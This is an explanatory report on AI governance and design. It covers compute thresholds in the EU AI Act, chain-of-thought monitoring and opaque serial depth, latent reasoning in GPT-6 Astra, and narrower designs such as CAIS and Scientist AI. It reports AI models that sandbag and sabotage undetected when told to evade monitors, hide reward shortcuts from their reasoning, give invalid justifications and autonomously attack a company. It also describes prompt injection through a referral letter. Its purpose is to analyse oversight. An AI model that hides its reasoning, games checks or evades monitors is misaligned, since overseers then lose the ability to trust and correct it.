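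Most of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI by what people use it for, such as hiring or medical devices. That approach doesn't suit a model with thousands of uses, so lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models. The Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document how these models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

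Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. By these figures, GPT-3 would count as general-purpose, and GPT-4 would probably also count as a systemic risk.

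Compute is a poor measure of danger. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. That is less than a quarter of the EU's higher threshold, and a model that produces only DNA probably isn't general-purpose under the Act anyway. A 2023 US executive order addressed this problem with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

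The threshold also counts only training compute. A model can become more capable by thinking for longer, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still getting further in its simulated attacks at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable. The threshold also does little to distinguish between the largest models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are almost certainly both far above 10²⁵ FLOP, yet one failed every attempt at Zero Energy and the other succeeded in every run it completed.

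Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defends it as a first filter for deciding which models to inspect more closely. A regulator can measure compute cheaply, and a company can estimate it before training begins, but AISI could learn that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy only by testing the finished model.

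## How internal design decides what people can check

A test can show that a model attacks a stranger's software, but not what the model was trying to achieve. To find that out, developers mostly read its chain of thought, which tells them a lot because a standard transformer can't reason for long without writing something down. Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read.

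### Why a transformer writes down its reasoning

To produce one token, a transformer passes its vectors up through its layers once. Each layer can use results from the layers below, including results for earlier tokens, but it can't send anything back down. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

Suppose a model with 93 layers, as many as Kimi K3 has, must work out what a program does over 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If one layer can do at most one step, the model needs at least six passes, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least five times. Real layers don't match steps of reasoning so neatly, but a fixed number of layers still limits how many dependent steps a model can do in one pass.

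*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory and gives two reasons why reading it might expose a model that intends to misbehave. Some tasks are too long for the model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models tend to write it out even when they don't need to. The first reason is more dependable because the need for working memory would remain even if training removed the habit. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst dangers, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning.

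People can usually understand a model's written reasoning because pretraining taught the model to use words much as people do. The architecture only ensures that some of the reasoning passes through tokens, and a model could in principle give those tokens meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

Reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026).

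### Measuring reasoning that nobody can read

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between tokens, since a layer in one design may do far more than a layer in another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more exact measure called **opaque serial depth**, the length of the longest chain of step-by-step computation that can run in a system without passing through something people can read.

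To calculate it, they break the network into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or changes one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest path through the circuit counts. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

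Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. For a function *f*,

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

The number of operations in *C* may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit. For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the formula to each stretch of computation between readable points, usually tokens, and take the largest result.

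Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part | Multiply by parameters | Add up the inputs | Set negatives to zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **9** |

The first layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. The other two parts each add four numbers, which takes two steps.

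Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is usually impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the bounds are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Its bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only 20.

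The measure matters for safety because planning seems to need depth. If widely believed mathematical conjectures hold, a shallow circuit of reasonable size can't solve some planning problems, even if it does many operations in parallel. To solve them, a shallow model would have to write down part of the plan.

### How the designs compare

The formulas below show how depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the length of each vector *D* and the number of tokens *T*. The letter O means that they leave out constant factors. The last column uses an invented model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and about a million tokens. For latent reasoning, the model takes *K* = 10,000 unreadable thinking steps.

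| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 3,300 |
| Recurrent network | O((*L* + *T*) log *D*) | 13.6 million |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | O(*LK*(log *T* + log *D*)) | 33 million |
| Model with a persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | None |

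In a recurrent network, an unreadable summary passes from each token to the next, so the chain of unreadable computation can run through the whole text. In **latent reasoning**, the model feeds its last layer's vector back into its first layer without turning it into a token, so each thinking step lengthens the chain by the full depth of the network. Meta's COCONUT is an early example.

A persistent memory can remove the limit on how much a model computes without producing readable text. If a model can store vectors, fetch them in a later session, work on them and store the result, one item in the memory may depend on months of computation that nobody has read. Notes in ordinary language don't have this effect, because people can read them.

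Text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds, gets a low figure if each draft consists only of readable tokens. But a model that rewrites thousands of words at once may be hard to follow even if every draft is in English.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate the bounds automatically, which gives figures about 28% higher than their hand calculations. For a mixture of experts that uses 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They conclude that mixtures probably have less opaque depth than ordinary transformers. This is plausible because experts run in parallel, so adding more of them makes a layer wider without adding steps that must happen in sequence.

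But the comparison exaggerates the difference. The mixture had 28 layers and processed 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and processed the longest text it accepts. With 48 layers, the mixture's figure would have been about 7,000. A mixture can also be very deep. Kimi K3, for example, has 93 layers.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The weakest part of this definition is that somebody has to decide which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that posted an earlier version on its blog in September. They count a point as readable if it meets three conditions:

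1. Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
2. Developers have not added new outputs that have no such meaning.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

A company can check these conditions before it trains a model, when the design is still easy to change. But the measure doesn't cover some of what happens later. For example, a model's chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish.

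Sheffield and colleagues also give a version of the bound that counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. This lowers the bound for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model from 4,490 to 1,954, even though the model is the same, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

By the new count, no open-weight model with a readable chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, ordinary scaling would double depth only every three to four years. Running a model through all its layers twice before each token would double depth immediately, and 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would multiply it by 1,000.

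The measure is less reliable for small differences. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has an unusually high figure, mostly because it repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps. That calculation uses no learned parameters and couldn't hide a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi K3's high figure more seriously. Its linear-attention layers carry an unreadable summary forward, but software can rearrange the updates to run partly in parallel, so the increase is moderate and much smaller than the formula for older recurrent networks implies.

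### The commercial pull towards unreadable reasoning

Writing every intermediate result as text is wasteful because a token can carry far less information than one of the model's internal vectors. The mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each token conveys at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17 bits. Each of its vectors has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. A vector could therefore carry up to about 1,900 times as much as a token, though a model would probably use only part of that capacity. *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the temptation to avoid text by pointing out that a model does subtle work across about 100 layers, then has to squeeze the result into words before it can continue.

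A design that does more calculation between tokens may also be cheaper to run. If it does twice as much calculation per token but needs a quarter as many tokens, it does half as much calculation in total. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, argues that this would give a company a commercial advantage, and accuses OpenAI of starting a race to get it.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its vectors through some of its layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Pachocki also said that Astra's computation was less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

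OpenAI has not published the design, so outsiders can't check this. If Pachocki is right, Astra is nothing like a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. But OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think a two- or threefold increase in depth over those models is possible. That would equal several years of ordinary growth. A small change to a looped design can also matter a great deal, because if the loops share their stored keys and values, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does in a recurrent network.

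Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn found that several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, and expected competitors to copy the method and take it further. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and one of the critics, Ryan Greenblatt, are both named on the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

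### What tests of Astra found

That paper called on developers to publish tests of how well people can monitor their models, and OpenAI did so for Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave both models competition maths problems and allowed no chain of thought. About half the time, Astra could solve problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if the problems had been in its training data. When the institute told the models to follow a rule about how to write their chains of thought, Astra did so 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though this control weakened over long stretches of reasoning. Astra also wrote in a more compressed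 style, which people could generally still understand, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning.

OpenAI then told Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went unnoticed too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that long reasoning has to pass through tokens. In other tests, where it wasn't told to hide anything, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

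These results don't show how much of the change came from looping. A model can also learn to do more in the same number of layers, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In an essay a few days later, he said monitoring was gradually becoming less effective, according to the summary in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*.

### What written reasoning can leave out

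Even in a shallow model, the chain of thought contains only part of the reasoning. The model might write down the harmless part of a plan and work out the incriminating part within its layers. Some harmful acts, such as deleting the wrong file, need almost no planning.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead without hiding anything, as when Claude Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons that made its actions look justified. A monitor needs to check whether the reasoning is valid as well as whether it seems malicious.

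Training can make the chain of thought even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes one such accident. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

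A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whichever works. A developer who counted only open admissions would have thought the model was improving quickly. Google cited the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also said that it avoids training models directly against its monitors, and urged other companies to keep their models' reasoning transparent. Zvi, summarising the report, adds that Argon can often defeat the monitors when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

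Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning when developers avoid deliberately penalising its content. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may also make its reasoning more pleasant. A penalty for long chains of thought can lead the model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor finds and then training again may gradually favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

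Korbak and colleagues don't recommend an absolute ban on supervising a model's reasoning, because supervision might also teach models to reason more safely. But a company that does this should expect to learn less from the reasoning text afterwards, and should test how much less.

### Reading the numbers directly

If the text becomes less informative, researchers will depend more on **interpretability**, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. It can already reveal things the text doesn't, such as the "toxic persona" feature in misaligned copies of GPT-4o and the internal signs that Mythos 5 was aware of doing something it should not.

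But recognising a feature is much easier than following a whole plan. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses a copy of a model retrained to describe the original's internal activity in words. Another part of the tool tries to reconstruct that activity from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Researchers can read the description, but with enough training it could become a code that helps reconstruction and means something different from what it appears to mean.

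Researchers have made some progress in interpreting designs that reason partly in vectors. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often work out what the unreadable part of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, represents. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expect them to work less well on larger models. A model that does most of its reasoning in vectors may follow several lines of thought at once, or use concepts people have no words for. After testing Astra, OpenAI said that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. A company that adopts latent reasoning now would give up the readable text before those methods are ready.

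## Designs that would be narrower or more constrained

If people can't reliably check a general agent's goals, a developer can limit what the agent can do. Five proposals do this by limiting different properties.

| Proposal | Breadth | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services (2019) | Limited in each service, not in the whole | Not limited | Limited to one task at a time |
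| Scientist AI (2025) | Not limited | Not limited | Removed from the main model |
| Aguirre's proposal (2025) | High only if one of the others is low | High only if one of the others is low | High only if one of the others is low |
| Humanist superintelligence (2025) | Limited | Not limited | Limited |
| Domain-specific superintelligence (2026) | Limited in each model, not in the whole | Not limited | Not directly limited |

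### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed replacing the single superintelligent agent with a large collection of AI services. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service does one task with limited resources in a limited time. The main example in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is translation. A translator takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry and history to translate well, but it doesn't need a plan that continues after the job is done. Drexler therefore limits the task and leaves the system's knowledge unrestricted.

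Some services would build others by interpreting requests, suggesting designs and running tests. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, and people could test each service before releasing it. Drexler concluded that general agents would add little of value. The plan would need no special funding, since cloud companies were already selling AI as services. It would reduce the danger of one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. But criminals could still use the services, and Drexler warned that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent.

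The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that powerful services would be hard to make safe, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. For example, while writing *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide that work between one service for understanding and another for writing. He also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so merging services that need the same abilities would be more efficient.

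General pretraining has since confirmed the argument about shared abilities. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many uses) and gave the impression that companies would train a new model for each task. Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies his framework to language models. The framework still describes a company that runs one model behind many limited products. But those limits are in the surrounding software, so anyone who gets past them can use the whole model. The success of Claude Code also counts against Drexler's claim that general agents would add little.

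### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to keep a model's breadth and capability but remove its goals. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design.

The design first changes the training data. Suppose somebody writes on a forum that antibiotics cure flu. An ordinary language model learns to produce that sentence in similar contexts. In the Scientist AI's data, the sentence becomes "a forum user wrote that antibiotics cure flu", which is true. The model must also estimate whether antibiotics do cure flu, and use that estimate to help explain why people write what they do. It likewise treats threats and flattery as behaviour to explain rather than imitate.

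The second change is that training never rewards the model for what happens after it answers. The Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of data, so flattering a user can't improve its score the way it can for a chatbot trained on human approval.

Ordinary software then decides whether to release each answer. It queries the model for the probability *p* of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set limit. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000 with an answer and one in 10,000 without, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so the software would withhold the answer under a limit of 1.

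Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in 10 million and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. But nobody has measured either number for a real model.

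Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together. Suppose a plan needs 20 false judgements that an action is safe, each with a 10% chance of occurring. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. If one flaw causes all of them, such as a blind spot about a certain kind of chemical, the chance is 10%. The safety case therefore depends heavily on whether training creates such shared flaws. They argue that nothing in training directly favours such flaws, but they leave this as an assumption to test.

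The proof doesn't cover human misuse, isolated mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper gives requirements for converting the training data but no finished method. LawZero's research page listed no trained Scientist AI in November 2026.

Governments and donors are paying for the work. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million, and NVIDIA gave it computing resources in July 2026. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Anthropic spent more than twenty times that on computing for training, research and internal use in half a year. The gap matters because Bengio wants the Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and thinks it must be at least as smart as they are, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hopes a demonstration will persuade governments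 or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

### Domain-specific superintelligence

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, proposes replacing one large general model with many small expert models, mainly to save energy and improve reasoning. A small general model would receive each question, split it up and send the parts to the experts. Parts of a question about a new drug, for example, might go to a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would then reconcile their answers.

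Each expert would learn from structured knowledge as well as text. A knowledge graph, for example, stores facts as links, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" and "severe kidney disease makes metformin dangerous". Software can combine these links to produce a question about which drug to avoid for a patient with both conditions, along with its answer. Belova and colleagues think current models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming because those fields already have this kind of structure.

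They expect the energy used per question to fall by orders of magnitude. Computation may fall by less, because large models already use only some of their parameters for each token. If a router with 3 billion parameters and two experts with 8 billion each all process the same text, they use 19 billion parameters per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, about 5.5 times as many. The small models save much more memory, since Kimi K3 has to store 2.8 trillion parameters. A hospital could run the small models on its own computers and keep its patients' records there.

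The main risk of narrower designs is lower quality. In earlier comparisons, small models often improved when specialised but still did worse than large general ones. The Princeton group built a medical prototype, QwQ-Med-3, by training a general 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 24,000 problems made from a medical knowledge graph. It beat leading reasoning models in 2025, but on a test the group had designed. It also started from a general model, so it doesn't show that a specialised model can work without general pretraining.

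*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a much narrower prototype, Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters trained only on simulations of how beams bend under load. Its output always had the right structure, and its perplexity was 1.08, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 93% on average. Neither result directly measures whether an engineer could trust its calculations. The model can't help anyone write malware, but the physics software that produced its training data can already analyse beams.

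### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

Aguirre's proposal would allow AI systems to have high levels of any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold could remain superhuman at predicting protein shapes, a driverless car could act without supervision, and a very capable general model could answer questions. Governments would prevent companies from building systems that combined all three properties at a high level.

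He would enforce this partly by capping computing power at 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. The training cap is twice what Grok 4 used in 2025. The largest training runs have recently grown fivefold a year, which means doubling in about five months, so some models may already exceed the cap.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to control, because a developer can add it after training. A government that allowed very capable general chatbots would also have to watch how people used them. Limiting breadth or capability during training would be easier to enforce, but would make the model less useful than limiting autonomy would. Developers would bear much of the cost, since general agents such as Claude Code bring in much of their revenue. Taxpayers would fund the inspectors.

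### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has voluntarily promised something similar. Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman wants systems that greatly outperform people in particular fields but have limited autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that such systems would be easier to control than an unlimited superintelligence. He later said that companies must be able to contain a system before they try to give it good aims, according to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*.

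His examples are medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The companion would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, so it would need to be nearly as broad as a general chatbot. Microsoft also sells general-purpose technology. The website hosting Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) advertises a reasoning model and a programming model that works as an agent.

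The medical system, MAI-DxO, has produced the most impressive results of these proposals. It receives a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. In 2025 Suleyman reported that it solved 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. A later study in *Science* used 304 such cases and 325 from emergency departments. Tabletowo's *Czy AI zastąpi lekarzy?* reports that the system scored 83% on the difficult cases, while doctors scored 36% with access to the web and medical literature and 22% without it. Suleyman's claim that the system can be four times as accurate as a doctor therefore applies only to doctors without that access.

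MAI-DxO is also less narrow than it sounds, because the 2025 version had a general model play several doctors with different jobs, such as suggesting diagnoses and questioning them. With OpenAI's o3 it reached 85% accuracy, but o3 alone reached about 79%. Microsoft paid for the medical part, but most of the system's ability came from a model that OpenAI had already paid to develop.

### A diagnosis service built in two ways

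Suppose a hospital wants AI to help diagnose patients in its emergency department. It could use a general agent with access to medical records, the web, email and the system for ordering tests. Or it could use four limited parts:

1. A reader turns the patient's notes into a fixed form.
2. A predictor gives the probability of each likely diagnosis.
3. A test chooser picks from an approved list.
4. A checker estimates the risk of each proposed test.

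Ordinary software passes the form from one part to the next, and a doctor approves each test. None of the parts can browse the web or send email.

A man arrives with chest pain. He is probably having a heart attack, but he could have a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Doctors need to tell these apart quickly, because blood thinners help with a heart attack but can kill someone with a tear. His notes mention that his brother died suddenly at 40, which could point to an inherited weakness of the aorta.

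| Event | General agent | Limited parts |
|---|---|---|
| The notes mention the brother's death | The agent can connect it with the chest pain and order a scan | The predictor never learns of it if the form has no place for it |
| A referral letter contains hidden instructions | The agent might email patients' records to a stranger | The reader might enter false symptoms |
| The model is overconfident about a heart attack | It may order the wrong treatment | The checker or the doctor may catch the error |
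| The patient's insurer refuses to pay | The agent can write an appeal | The hospital needs another system |

The limited parts prevent most of the harm an AI could do outside the hospital, but they don't prevent wrong diagnoses and can even cause some. If each of three handovers keeps all the important information 98% of the time, about 6% of cases lose something important (1 − 0.98³). This is Ngo's objection about dividing up a task, and in an emergency department a patient could die because of the lost detail. The hospital could add a free-text box for anything unusual, but that would again let hidden instructions through.

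Approval takes time too. With 200 patients a day, three tests each and two minutes per approval, doctors would spend a total of 20 hours a day approving tests. If they approved only the riskiest test for each patient, the total would be under seven hours. A hospital with too few doctors would be tempted to remove that approval as well, especially after months without a serious mistake.

The hospital could also use the best general model as its predictor, but give it only the form and let it return only probabilities. The hospital would still benefit from the model's broad medical knowledge, and the model would have no way to email a stranger. Much of the danger in this example comes from what the model has access to, so the hospital can reduce that danger without training a narrower model. But someone who stole the general model could still use it for hacking, which they couldn't do with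 a model trained only for diagnosis.

### Whether joined parts become a general agent

Ngo expected that a collection of services would need an overseer to choose and combine them. To handle any new task, the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so it might be as dangerous as the agent the services were meant to replace. He also expected companies to remove people from the process to save time, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice adds nothing by approving it.

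Belova and colleagues' proposal supports the first part of this objection, since they expect their collection of experts, directed by a small model, to approach the breadth of AGI. A Scientist AI can also become part of an agent. If software repeatedly queries it for the action that would most probably achieve a goal, and carries out that action, the whole system is an agent even though the predictor has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor in this way. They propose using it to check each action for harm, but their proof doesn't cover the resulting agent.

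Drexler had already argued in his report that a group of systems need not behave like one agent. Its members can compete and criticise each other, and he thought secret cooperation between them would be easy to disrupt. That is plausible for systems built separately, with different information, but less convincing if they all run on one model, because they may make the same errors. In the UK's test of Mythos 5, agents even found and used messages left by agents in other runs.

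The danger depends largely on what joins the parts. In the hospital, fixed software runs four parts in one order, which engineers can test thoroughly. If a model could instead choose any of ten services at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 possible sequences, before counting the different messages it could send, and nobody could test them all. Joining narrow parts restores breadth, but it needn't restore autonomy if people keep control of the connections.

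### Whether competitors would follow

A company that limits its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem. His company also had commercial reasons for its plan. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the plan as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on worldwide cooperation to stop people from building unlimited agents.

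Some of the proposals are meant to avoid the problem by making the safer design more attractive. Belova and colleagues promise lower costs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of predictions, customers also pay for agents that finish jobs, and a predictor alone can't finish them. LawZero's plan to monitor other companies' agents is more promising commercially, because those companies could buy a monitor without giving up their own products.

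Drexler argued that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI, since these decisions are rarely urgent and people can judge its advice. He expected more pressure to do so where speed matters, as in a battle or a financial market, and programming turned out to be another such case.

Liability could give companies a financial reason to sell more limited systems. Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Aguirre would apply this to the developers of systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treat narrower or more passive systems more leniently. Suppose a supplier would earn an extra $2 million a year by selling the hospital a general agent, but the agent adds a 1% yearly chance of causing $300 million of harm. The expected harm is $3 million a year, so a supplier that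 had to pay for it would expect to earn more by selling the limited parts.

That fails if the supplier has only $50 million. It can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $500,000 and the agent is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $3 million a year. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI describe insurance as a complement to clear liability rules, not a replacement (LawAI (2025)). Insurance would work less well for new kinds of AI accident, because nobody can estimate how likely they are, and no insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions.

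For harms that large, governments would need to act before a system goes on sale. A medical regulator could license the four-part diagnosis service after testing it, and require a new licence if the supplier connected it to email or let a model choose the order of the steps. The rule would apply to every company selling to the country's hospitals, including foreign ones, so a careful supplier wouldn't lose those customers to a careless one. But it wouldn't stop a laboratory from building a general agent for its own research, or for customers in another country. It also wouldn't affect people who have already downloaded Kimi K3, because they can run it as an agent without a licensed supplier.
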